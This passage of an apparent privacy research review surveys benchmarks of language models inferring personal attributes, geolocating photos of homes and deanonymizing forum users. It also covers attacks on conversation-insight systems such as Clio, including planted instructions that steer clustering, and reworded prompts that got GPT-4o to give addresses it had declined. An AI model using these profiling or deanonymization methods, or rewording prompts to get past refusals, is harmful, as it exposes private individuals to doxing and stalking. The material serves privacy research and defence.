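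Annamalai and colleagues say that audits are most informative when they assume a stronger attacker than the most practical one. Anthropic could follow this advice at little risk by planting conversations about consenting volunteers in an unpublished run and giving the auditors the results.

### Safeguards in other companies' usage studies

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) covers 14.7 million interactions with Google's Gemini app, AI search and programming interface over two weeks in April 2026. It describes filters that remove contact details, financial records and health information before any other processing. Models then summarize each conversation, the pipeline discards the full text, and a second round of summaries describes clusters. Google drops clusters with fewer than ten users. Removing health information first would block CLIOPATRA's medical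 attack if the filters caught all of it, which Annamalai and colleagues doubt. The safeguards listed in the paper do not include differential privacy, although Google researchers built Urania, which uses it.

Google's *Understanding the AI economy* promises "the highest level of privacy protections". Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, because only a small team at Google has access to the final data. Restricting access also protects users, because attackers cannot read cluster descriptions that Google does not publish.

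OpenAI sorts messages into fixed categories and publishes the resulting statistics as Signals. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* claims differential privacy for single messages, which is a formal limit on what the statistics can reveal about each one. Anthropic's pilot has no such limit. OpenAI's limit is weaker for heavy users and loosens each time the company publishes new statistics about the same messages. By October 2026, the dataset had reached its third version, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that, for an earlier study that included users' jobs and education, researchers sent approved queries to a secure system that enforced a 100-user minimum.

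OpenAI has also studied business customers, whom Anthropic left out of its pilot. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations to their industries and, where available, to workers' job titles. They grouped the titles into broad classes, published only aggregates and did not read customers' messages. Job titles and employers are strong quasi-identifiers, so the study's safety depends heavily on how broad the published groups are.

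Microsoft's study of health conversations in Copilot resembles Clio most closely. As Annamalai and colleagues describe it, software removes personal details, and a language model then writes summaries that should not repeat the user's words. Because the same model also groups the conversations, Annamalai and colleagues suspect that planted instructions could put an attacker's chats in the target's group without relying on similar wording, but they have not tested this. The 200-user minimum in Microsoft's other Copilot study would make an attack harder only if the attacker could not create 200 accounts.

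## Benchmark tests of inferring personal attributes from text

To match a person to a published cluster, an attacker usually needs facts such as the person's age, job and home town. Many people never state these online, but language models can often infer them from ordinary posts. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of texts with answer keys, to measure how accurate these inferences are.

### From a remark to a ranked guess

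*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about getting stuck at a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the commuter in Melbourne, because drivers use this maneuver mainly there.

Most remarks could come from several places. Suppose someone writes on an English-language forum in the last week of January: "Back to school on Monday and thirty new names to learn, so one last swim if I can find my togs." The thirty names suggest a teacher, and therefore an adult of working age. "Togs" means swimwear in New Zealand, Ireland and Queensland, but is less common in the rest of Australia. The date points to Australia or New Zealand, where the summer holidays are ending, since Irish schools go back in early January.

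An attacker can combine these cues using Bayes' rule. For each place, she multiplies the share of forum users who live there by the probability of each cue there, then divides the result by the sum of the results for all places. The figures in the table are invented.

| Place | Share of users | Would say "togs" | School restarts that week | Probability after both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | 2% | 60% | 80% | 48% |
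| New Zealand | 2% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Rest of Australia | 6% | 5% | 80% | 12% |
| Ireland | 3% | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| Elsewhere | 87% | 0.1% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The best guess is Queensland, but it is more likely wrong than right. The correct answer is among the top three guesses 99% of the time. Benchmarks often report both how often the first guess is right (top-1 accuracy) and how often one of the first three is right (top-3 accuracy). The ranking also depends on the starting shares. If the forum had twice as many New Zealanders, New Zealand would come first.

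A language model normally guesses without doing this arithmetic. Its guesses reflect how its training text links words and topics to places and kinds of people, even where those links are inaccurate.

### The first large test

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 randomly chosen Reddit profiles and labeled up to eight attributes for each person by hand. They had nine models read the comments and make three guesses per attribute. GPT-4 did best, with a top-1 accuracy of 85.5% and a top-3 accuracy of 95.2%. The smallest model, Llama 2 7B, had a top-1 accuracy of 51%.

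The labeling took about 112 hours, while GPT-4 needed 5 to 20 seconds per profile. Staab and colleagues estimate that the model was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The speed estimate compares one person reading profiles with one person running many queries at once, as an attacker probably would.

### Agents that read whole posting histories

The 2023 test used short profiles, typically a few hundred words, that fit into a single prompt. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoProfiler, a system built to profile people with hundreds of posts. One agent plans the work, a second fetches posts in batches of ten, a third extracts personal details, and a fourth merges them into a profile and resolves contradictions. With GPT-4, profiling a Twitter user cost 59 cents and took about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a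 human.

Du and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5, Qwen 2 and Llama 3. With all six, it beat a single prompt on SynthPAI, a benchmark of invented Reddit users. The table shows the GPT-5 results beside those of GPT-4 on the real profiles from 2023. All figures are top-1 accuracy.

| Attribute | GPT-4, real profiles | GPT-5, one prompt, SynthPAI | GPT-5, agents, SynthPAI |
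|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

The agents' advantage disappeared when another team repeated the comparison. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) ran both methods with GPT-4o and scored them by the same rules. On SynthPAI, the single prompt got 88.7% right and AutoProfiler 88.3%. On the real Reddit histories of 208 people, which averaged 450 comments each, the single prompt got 92.1% of ages and sexes right and AutoProfiler 57.0%. AutoProfiler often failed to finish on long histories, but even on the 143 people for whom every method finished, it got 82.2% right and the single prompt 94.8%.

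Splitting the inference among several agents therefore seems to add little when one model can read a whole history at once. Agents may help more with collecting the text. In the 2025 study *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, GPT-4o and o3 visited accounts on X and inferred their owners' demographics without refusing, though their accuracy varied widely.

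The evidence for an inference often comes from a few posts. Khan and colleagues' own system, which links each guess to its sources, cited a median of about 3% of a person's comments. When they deleted the cited comments of 30 people whose attributes it had guessed correctly, it still got 73.3% right, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of random comments. A person who removes the most revealing posts may therefore remain easy to profile, because other posts contain similar cues.

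### Labels that come from guessing

The 85.5% accuracy in the 2023 test is a rate of agreement with human guessers. Staab and colleagues did not know the Reddit users' real attributes, so they inferred them from the same comments, with help from web searches and forum names, and scored the models only on labels they were fairly sure of. When two labelers checked a quarter of the data, they agreed on 222 of 246 such labels. This shows that the labels are consistent, but if both labelers mistook a woman for a man, the model would be marked correct only if it made the same mistake.

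The scoring also leaves out attributes the labelers could not guess. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the test covers 1,066 of them. GPT-4 got about 911 right, or 22% of the 4,160. Staab and colleagues also drew the comments from forums likely to contain personal details, so most Reddit users probably reveal less. They rated about a quarter of all their labels as very easy to guess, as when someone mentions having a master's degree.

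*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynthPAI, a benchmark that avoids guessing about real people but excludes people whose attributes are hard to infer from their writing. The team used GPT-4 to invent 300 people and had language models write 7,823 comments in their names, with instructions to reflect each profile strongly without stating the attributes. Human reviewers then checked which attributes a reader could infer, and the team kept a label only if it matched the invented profile. For example, if a 60-year-old character wrote like a student and the reviewers guessed 20, the age label would be dropped.

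Human judges could barely tell SynthPAI's comments from real ones, and 18 models showed the same general patterns on them as on real data. The dataset is therefore useful for comparing methods. It is much weaker evidence about how often a model would be right about a stranger, because every cue in it supports the correct answer.

A benchmark of this kind also gives a model no credit for declining to guess. *DAIQ* (2025) instead asks models about the people who wrote questions that contain no demographic evidence, so the only correct response is to abstain. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gives models three facts about an invented person and counts the claims the models make about 12 other attributes. It reports that models fabricate such details and that their self-checks are misleading.

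### Easy majorities and memorized text

A model can also score high because the question is easy, as when it guesses the gender of users on a forum where most are men. Staab and colleagues ruled this out in a separate test on a dataset of Twitter users with known genders, half men and half women. GPT-4 identified the gender of 1,715 of 1,900 people (90%) from 100 tweets per person. The best specialized system in a 2018 competition had reached 82% on a similar dataset.

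The models may have seen some of these public texts in training. To check this for the Reddit comments, Staab and colleagues gave models the beginnings of 720 long comments and asked them to continue. The models reproduced almost nothing except well-known jokes, quotations and web addresses. Word-for-word memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although a model could still have learned about a person from other pages. The risk is greater in Du and colleagues' Twitter test, which included celebrities and used GPT-4 to judge whether the guesses about them were correct.

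*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) avoided most of these problems. In the study, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and reported their own age and country. The histories were private, so Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the model that made the guesses, is very unlikely to have been trained on them. Zaman and Garimella first removed messages in which people directly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity.

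The guesses in each category were scored with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, and the scores were averaged in proportion to category size. The table compares the model's scores with those from always guessing the largest category and from a conventional classifier trained on features of the text.

| Attribute | Largest category | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
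|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age, in four brackets | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model guessed gender correctly about 76% of the time, only 10 percentage points better than always guessing "man". It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they asked about software or finance. As a result, a guess of "woman" was much more informative, raising the probability that the person was a woman from 34% to 76%, while a guess of "man" raised the probability that the person was a man only from 66% to 79%.

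Country was easier to infer, partly because the model could identify Brazilians by their Portuguese. When the model named Nigeria or Pakistan, it was nearly always right, but it missed almost half of the Pakistanis. It tended to place fluent English speakers in the United States or Britain. Its precision was high partly because the sample contained no Bangladeshis or Ghanaians it could have mistaken for Pakistanis or Nigerians. Some place names may also have remained in the text and helped the model. Zaman and Garimella write that they removed named entities, but they describe using named-entity software only to count disclosures.

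The model did little better than the conventional classifier on age, and correctly classified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In Khan and colleagues' test on Reddit, by contrast, GPT-4o got about 90% of ages right, judged against the ages users had displayed beside their names. Their scoring accepted near misses and age ranges, and people may reveal more about their stage of life on a forum than to a chatbot.

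Models can therefore infer gender and country more accurately than simple baselines when checked against self-reported answers. Accuracy for age seems to depend heavily on the kind of text. The evidence for occupation, income and relationship status comes mainly from invented people and from labels that human readers guessed, although Llama 3.3 inferred education with an F1 of 0.78 and income with an F1 of 0.56 from the chats of 212 Indian donors. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of Llama 3.3 and would probably do better.

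### Whether the model knows when it is right

An attacker needs calibrated confidence to know when to abstain, meaning that guesses made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Du and colleagues' system rated its confidence in each inference from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers judged 1,000 of its inferences about Reddit users and accepted every one rated 4 or 5. But 98% of all inferences were rated 4 or 5, leaving too few low ratings to show whether low-confidence inferences are wrong more often. The judges also could not check the inferences against facts about the users' real lives.

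*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested newer models on three students' handwritten answers to a question about happiness. The students were 17, 28 and 45, and the youngest wrote the most formal answer. Six models had to match the answers to the students, which random guessing would get right a third of the time. Claude Fable 5 was right in 94% of cases with an average stated confidence of 67%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 63% with an average of 64%, and DeepSeek V4 in 23% with an average of 88%. For five of the six models, higher confidence did not go with higher accuracy.

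The models did much worse without the list of ages to choose from. Claude Fable 5 estimated the 17-year-old's age to within three years, or gave a range that included it, in only 26% of attempts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 33%. Lee chose three texts whose style runs against the writers' ages, so these rates are weak evidence of how well models do on ordinary writing. They do show that a current model can be confidently wrong about the kind of person SynthPAI leaves out.

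### What remains after a model summarizes the text

Readers of an insights system's output do not see the posts or chats themselves. Suppose the teacher from the forum asked a chatbot for ways to learn thirty names. The facet might be "user wants ideas for learning pupils' names", which would reveal the job but omit the word "togs". Readers could still have the calendar cue, because published studies usually give the dates they cover. Under the invented figures, the date alone would give a 19% probability that the teacher is in Queensland, down from 48%, and a 58% probability for the rest of Australia.

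Experiments on rewriting show a similar split between wording and content. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B polish texts by people with known traits. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, then tested them on the original and polished versions. The table gives the F1 scores.

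| Trait | Random guessing | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 |
| Political affiliation | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 |

Rewriting removed about 85% of the classifiers' advantage over chance for age, but only 36% for gender and 42% for political affiliation. An attacker who trained a classifier on rewritten texts might recover more. However, polishing keeps almost all the content, while a facet reduces a whole conversation to a sentence or two.

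Cues from dialect and native language are among the more easily lost. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained models to identify authors' native languages from the English abstracts of research papers. Accuracy fell from 73% for papers published up to 2015 to 63% for papers from 2023 to 2025, and rewriting the abstracts with a language model caused a larger drop. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), which studies how well software can still recognize an author after such rewriting, also finds that it degrades style more than meaning.

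Cues in the content are harder to remove. In *Beyond PII* (2025), people rewrote texts to hide a personal attribute and often changed the meaning without preventing the inference. Staab and colleagues used commercial software to mask names, places, dates and numbers in the Reddit comments, much as Clio's instructions exclude proper nouns. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. Across the attributes tested, masking cut accuracy from 85% to 44% on the easiest examples, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, because those depended more on context than on names.

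In the closest experiment on summaries, *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies could infer patients' race from model-written clinical summaries better than chance, even though the summaries rarely mentioned race. The classifier probably relied on mentions of other illnesses, social history and patterns of care. But each of those summaries describes one patient in detail, which a cluster summary should never do.

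The CLIOPATRA experiments counted how often a patient's details appeared in Clio's facets, but the chats stated those details, so the counts do not show how well a model could infer unstated ones. No published experiment appears to have compared guesses about the same people from their chats, their facets and the resulting cluster summaries. Donated histories like those in Zaman and Garimella's work would make this comparison possible. Guesses would probably be less accurate from facets than from chats, and least accurate from cluster summaries. A correct guess from a cluster summary would also describe the group rather than a particular person in it.

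## Benchmark tests of locating people from photos and text

The attacker in the bankruptcy example needed to know that Kari lives in Norway to use the Norwegian row of the table. Many people who never name their town online post photos of it, and language models that accept images can often infer the location from those photos.

### How a model locates a picture

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu locates a picture of a country road. Casapu is the 2025 world champion of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players locate Google Street View scenes. A white house with a red hipped roof suggests Spain or Portugal to him. Trees that look like eucalyptus narrow this to northern Portugal or Galicia, in Spain. The signposts are flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly answers Galicia.

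For *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) collected 800 such explanations from Casapu and two other top players. The players most often mention roadside infrastructure, such as poles and bollards, followed by plants and architecture. A model learns similar associations from captioned or place-labelled pictures in its training data, but it often cannot explain its answers. Talreja and colleagues found that models tend to name a place first and then justify it, sometimes with details that are not in the picture. They scored how well each explanation agreed with an expert's. Other experts averaged an F1 of 0.57 and the best model 0.44, while a model that was given the place but not the picture scored 0.18. An attacker therefore cannot rely on a model's explanation to check its answer.

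An agent can also gather more evidence. The agent in *GeoVista* (2025) enlarges part of the picture or searches the web, considers the result, and repeats until it answers or runs out of turns. *Thinking with Map* (2026) adds place lookups, maps and satellite images.

### Measuring the error

Most benchmarks measure the distance between the model's guess and the true location. They report the median error and the share of guesses within 1, 25 and 200 km, which correspond roughly to a neighborhood, a city and a region.

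A model can have a large median error and still locate many photos precisely, and models with similar medians can differ in how often they do so. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports nearly the same median error for Claude Sonnet 5 (384 km) and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 (385 km), but Kimi placed 16.7% of the photos within 1 km, compared with 9.9% for Sonnet.

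Locating a person to a neighborhood leaves far fewer candidates than locating them to a city. At an illustrative 2,000 people per square kilometer, a city-level guess with a radius of 25 km covers 1,963 square kilometers and 3.9 million people, while a neighborhood-level guess with a radius of 1 km covers about 6,300 people. Out of 8 billion people, the city-level guess provides 11 bits of information and the neighborhood-level guess 20. Suppose the attacker also knows that the target is a nurse, a woman and born in a given year. By the shares used earlier for the anonymous writer, about one person in 2,500 fits that description, which leaves about 1,600 women in the city-level circle and two or three in the neighborhood-level circle.

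Even a city-level guess can endanger someone who has moved to escape a violent partner. It is also more precise than an attacker needs to choose the right row in a table broken down by country.

### From specialized systems to general models

According to *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026), the early system IM2GPS searched a large image database for the closest matches to a photo, while the later PlaNet divided the world into cells and used a neural network to choose one. *PIGEON* (2024) presents a system trained on Street View that took four images of each place as input. It ranked among the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players, won all six games against one of the world's best professionals, and placed 40.4% of its guesses within 25 km. Its median error was 44.4 km, according to the paper's supplement.

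General models caught up in 2025 without special training. The programmer Simon Willison describes a match in which OpenAI's o3 narrowly beat a player just below GeoGuessr's top division. Newer models were not always better. In an August 2025 test by the investigative group Bellingcat, republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), two versions of GPT-5 placed a Dutch beach with a Ferris wheel in France. Most older models had recognized that it was in the Netherlands, though they picked the wrong town.

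### Photos that could expose a home

For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 iPhone photos in six parts of California. They staged the kinds of pictures that people post of themselves, because landmarks and street scenes are a poor test of how well a model can find somebody's house. They sorted most of the photos into three levels of risk. Level 1 shows an identifiable person away from home, level 2 shows a home or its immediate surroundings with no identifiable person, and level 3 shows an identifiable person at or near home.

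In one benchmark test, 13 models and 268 people without expertise, who could search the internet, tried to identify an address. California law treats location data as sensitive if it places someone within a radius of 1,850 feet (564 meters), an area of one square kilometer.

| Who guessed | Photos answered | Median error of the answers | All photos placed within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
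| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 30.0 km | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

GPT-4o's median error is misleadingly low because the model answered only about one photo in eight, probably the easiest ones. The last column counts every photo, so it is the fairest comparison. Gemini did three times as well as the non-experts, but still missed the 564-meter circle for four photos in five.

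The models had the most trouble locating the photos that would do the most harm. On average, the share of photos they placed within 564 meters fell by 11.1 percentage points from level 1 to level 2, and by another 2.8 points at level 3. A separate set of 46 photos showed the surroundings mainly as reflections, such as in a car's bodywork, and the models placed only 3.5% of these within that distance.

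### How often models decline

Luo and colleagues counted a photo as answered only if the model gave an address in the requested format, so the unanswered photos include vague replies as well as refusals. With a reworded prompt, GPT-4o gave an address for 73.8% of the photos it had left unanswered, and it placed 11.6% of these photos within 564 meters. Claude Opus 4 answered 94.0% of its own unanswered photos but placed only 3.9% that close. Opus had apparently been declining photos that it could rarely locate anyway, whereas GPT-4o's non-answers had protected more people.

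Refusals were rare in Bellingcat's latest test, which used 52 photos (Postma and Ramalho, 2026, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*). The commercial tool GeoSeer declined four photos and Mistral's model declined one. This does not show that models have become more willing to locate homes, because this test and the earlier one used different photos.

### Late-2026 models and expert players

Postma and Ramalho's 52 photos had never appeared online, so no model could have memorized them. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half the photos within 25 km of where they were taken, and several models placed at least 10 (19%) within 1 km. No model came close to locating every photo exactly.

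Anthropic asked its models to locate 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos without tools or metadata. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37.0 km and placed 23.7% of the photos within 1 km. Claude Opus 5 had a much larger median error, 181 km, but still placed 18.0% within 1 km. In *Where or Who?* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested two other recent models on 4,536 Flickr photos and 5,000 user-uploaded street photos from the mapping service Mapillary.

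| Model and photos | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Flickr | 24.3% | 41.0% | 54.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Flickr | 17.2% | 29.0% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, street photos | 7.0% | 15.7% | 37.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, street photos | 6.1% | 11.7% | 26.8% |

Three teams tested models on different sets of photos and found that good models locate roughly a fifth of the photos to within 1 km, although photos of ordinary streets are much harder to locate.

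Anthropic compares the models' errors on outdoor photos with the 151 km median error of players in GeoGuessr's top division, and concludes that the best models are approaching "superhuman capabilities". But the players could look around and move in Street View scenes. The models saw single Flickr photos, and Anthropic had removed the ones that were impossible to locate, so the comparison cannot separate skill from the difficulty of the pictures.

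Talreja and colleagues tested models and three players on scenes from the same collection. The players named the right country for 97.3%, 96.7% and 90.0% of the scenes they saw, compared with 91.2% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model is now old, and no published test appears to have compared late-2026 models with top players on identical pictures. Ordinary people did worse than the leading models even in 2025, so that comparison is less doubtful.

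### Familiar pictures and leftover coordinates

A model might recognize a picture from its training data instead of working out the location. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025) puts the chance that a model has seen a particular Street View image near zero, because there are billions of them. That estimate is too reassuring, because a model could have seen the same street from a few meters away, or learned which countries go with which Street View camera. GeoGuessr experts also use the camera and the car as cues. Gemini 3 Pro got the country right for 90.4% of Talreja and colleagues' Street View scenes, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 66.4% of the Mapillary photos. Camera and car cues may explain part of the gap, though the models and places also differ.

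Memorization of individual Flickr photos seems to matter little. Jiang and colleagues found that only 0.55% of Gemini's guesses fell within 10 meters of the true location, compared with 14.35% for a system whose database contained some of the test photos. Anthropic got similar results with photos from after its models' training cutoff.

Famous places probably raise the scores, since people upload more pictures of sights than of ordinary roads, but they can also mislead models. One of Anthropic's photos showed the Stags Head, a pub in Cape Town. A better-known pub of that name in New Zealand misled Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which guessed Wellington and Melbourne, while Mythos 5 answered correctly.

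Phones often store coordinates in a photo's file, so a fair test has to remove them. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) notes that earlier methods often used such metadata. However, models do not always rely on it. When the player in Willison's account gave o3 false coordinates in Bangkok, the model detected that they did not match a scene from the Andes.

Coordinates can also be visible in the picture. Jiang and colleagues found them printed on 274 of the 5,000 Mapillary photos. Gemini placed 348 of the 5,000 within 1 km. If it read the coordinates on all 274, it placed only 74 of the other 4,726 photos within 1 km, which is 1.6%, compared with 7.0% for the full set. A small, older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, placed 4.4% within 1 km but only 4.9% within 25 km, which is hard to explain unless it was mostly reading the coordinates.

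### Recognizing the photographer

Jiang and colleagues' main finding is that specialized systems, which learn from or search a collection of located photos, can score higher when that collection includes other photos from the test accounts. Most test photos came from such accounts in four of the five benchmarks they checked. PLONK, the leading specialized system on the Mapillary photos, named the right country for 73.6% of them. This fell to 46.9% when the team retrained it without any photos from the test accounts, but barely changed when they removed as many random photos instead. General models do not search such a collection, so Gemini moved from fourth place to first when the test accounts' photos were excluded.

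A system that copied the location of the most similar photo chose one from the same account 57.9% of the time, compared with an expected 32.3% if its choices were unrelated to who took the photos. Photos from one account share a camera and the photographer's habits as well as places. Such matches are an error in a benchmark, but they may be a real risk for photographers, because someone who removes the location from one photo might be exposed by others that still have it.

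### Private interiors

Luo and colleagues left out the insides of private homes for legal and ethical reasons, so their results provide little evidence about photos taken in somebody's bedroom. Such photos usually contain fewer regional cues, but an attacker may be able to match the room itself. *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026) reports that Raven, formerly GeoSpy, sells police a tool that matches an interior photo to a particular property on Airbnb or the real-estate site Zillow. This method should not work on a home that has never appeared in a listing, but the published benchmarks may understate the risk for homes that have.

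### What zooming and searching add

Several teams have tested agents with and without tools to see which tools matter. In *REVERSE* (2026), a small Qwen model placed 32.3% of Flickr photos within 25 km without tools and 36.0% with them. Training it on 4 million geotagged photos raised the share without tools to 42.5%, and also training it to use the tools raised it to 45.4%. Most of the improvement came from the added knowledge of places. Before training, using tools lowered the share placed within 750 km from 62.6% to 60.9%.

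*SpotAgent* (2026) tested three tools separately and together. The agent placed 12.6% of photos within 1 km of their true location with only web search, 11.5% with only zooming, and 12.1% with only a tool that converts place names to coordinates. With all three, it placed 14.1%. *LocationAgent* (2026) found that searching by image helped more than searching by text, because a written description loses visual detail. With text search alone, the agent named the right city less often than the same model without tools, partly because its instructions forbade guesses without evidence.

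Stronger models may benefit more from tools. Luo and colleagues tested o3 on 50 Street View scenes from across the United States. It placed 16% of them within 564 meters of the true location without tools and 34% with them, and its median error fell from 6.4 to 1.1 km. The sample is small, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that tools help most in narrowing down a location that is already known to within a few kilometers, where the privacy risk is greatest.

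### Location hints in posts, captions and summaries

Anthropic also tested how precisely models can locate people from what they write. It used GeoText, a collection of geotagged tweets from 2010, and defined each person's home as the center of the area where they tweeted most. The models saw a week of posts from each of 1,697 users, without the coordinates, and could search the web. A monitor blocked searches that contained a user's pseudonym or copied their wording. Mythos Preview had a median error of 20.1 km, compared with 31.3 km for the weakest of the six models and 727 km for always guessing New York City. Anthropic's *GeoText User Geolocation* counts it as a miss at every distance when a model declined to locate a user.

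The old tweets could have been in the training data, so Anthropic gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asked where they lived. No model did better than always guessing New York, which is good evidence that the models weren't simply recalling where the users lived.

At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic examined how:

- 95 had named a dormitory, a venue, a street or something similar.
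- 17 had given themselves away through dialect, slang, local events, transit lines, sports teams or broadcasters.
- 23 were mostly lucky guesses, in which the model chose a city center and the user happened to live nearby.

An insights system that removes proper nouns would therefore remove most of the hints that led to a neighborhood, provided the model follows its instructions. Without such names, fewer than 20 of the 1,697 users could be placed in a neighborhood. City-level inference is more robust to removing names, as the masking test by Staab and colleagues showed.

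Written hints can also make a photo easier to locate. When Luo and colleagues had one model list a photo's visual clues for another, accuracy within 564 meters rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points on photos the second model had originally answered, but only 0.4 points on the rest. A model wrote these hints by looking at the photo, but a caption by someone who was there could add facts that the photo does not show.

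Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* found that models identified a photo's location more often than its date. Readers of a published study, however, usually already know the dates it covers. If a study covers two weeks in April and a cluster summary mentions insurance claims after a flood, an agent could look up which towns flooded then, even though the summary names none of them. The agent would still need a photo or a post to connect the cluster to one person.

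No published experiment appears to have tested whether models can infer location or other personal attributes from facets or cluster summaries. Researchers could test this for location by converting each GeoText user's posts into facets and asking the same models to locate the user from those facets.

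## Benchmark tests of agents matching anonymized records to people

An attacker who has worked out that an anonymous writer is a nurse in a certain Norwegian town still has to find her name. To measure how often agents succeed, researchers need to know who the writers are, but the writers they can identify are usually not anonymous. Two methods are commonly used to get around this. Researchers can take posts by people who use their real names, remove the names and other direct identifiers, and test whether an agent can identify the writers. Or they can split one person's posting history in two, treat the halves as separate accounts, and test whether an attacker can match them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods.

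### Finding names on the open web

Researchers collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, usernames, personal websites and code repositories. The summaries kept universities, hobbies, local businesses and the names of colleagues, since searching for those would not lead straight to the user. An agent with web search then tried to name each user, which cost $1 to $4 per person. Two smaller tests used Reddit accounts whose owners the researchers could identify.

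| People | Number | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
| Software engineers asking for career advice on Reddit | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |

The engineers were harder to identify, probably because many of their posts were about generic topics. To prevent misuse, Lermen and colleagues did not publish the agent they used.

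People who link a forum account to LinkedIn probably reveal more in their posts than people who hide their identity. The 67% is therefore probably too high for ordinary pseudonymous users, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to these users, but this is less certain because everyone in the main test had a LinkedIn page for the agent to find. If a target has no public page, any name the agent gives is wrong, and the test does not measure how often it would give one.

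### Searching a fixed pool of accounts

Web search also makes it hard to tell whether a successful match is due mainly to the agent or to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built an attack that starts from a LinkedIn profile and looks for the same person in a fixed pool of 89,000 Hacker News users.

1. Extract: a language model writes a short biography from each account's posts.
2. Search: an embedding model turns the biographies into lists of numbers, as Clio does with facets, and software selects the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
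3. Reason: Grok 4.1 Fast picks the likeliest of the 100 or none of them, and GPT-5.2 examines the pick more closely.
4. Calibrate: GPT-5.2 states its confidence, and the attacker discards answers below a threshold. A higher threshold raises precision and lowers recall.

For comparison, the team adapted a method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2008 for matching anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. The adapted version lists each person's attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. It adds up the weights of the attributes two people share and divides by the total weight of all attributes either has. An attribute that c users have gets a weight of 1/log(1 + c), so an employer with 10 users counts about four times as much as a programming language with 20,000.

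The table shows the recall of each method for 987 LinkedIn profiles, at three levels of precision.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full attack found about 445 people and made four or five mistakes. Search alone often put the right account near the top of the list, but a high similarity score did not reliably mean that the top account was correct. The reasoning step made a much bigger difference at 99% precision than at 90% because it could reject similar but wrong accounts.

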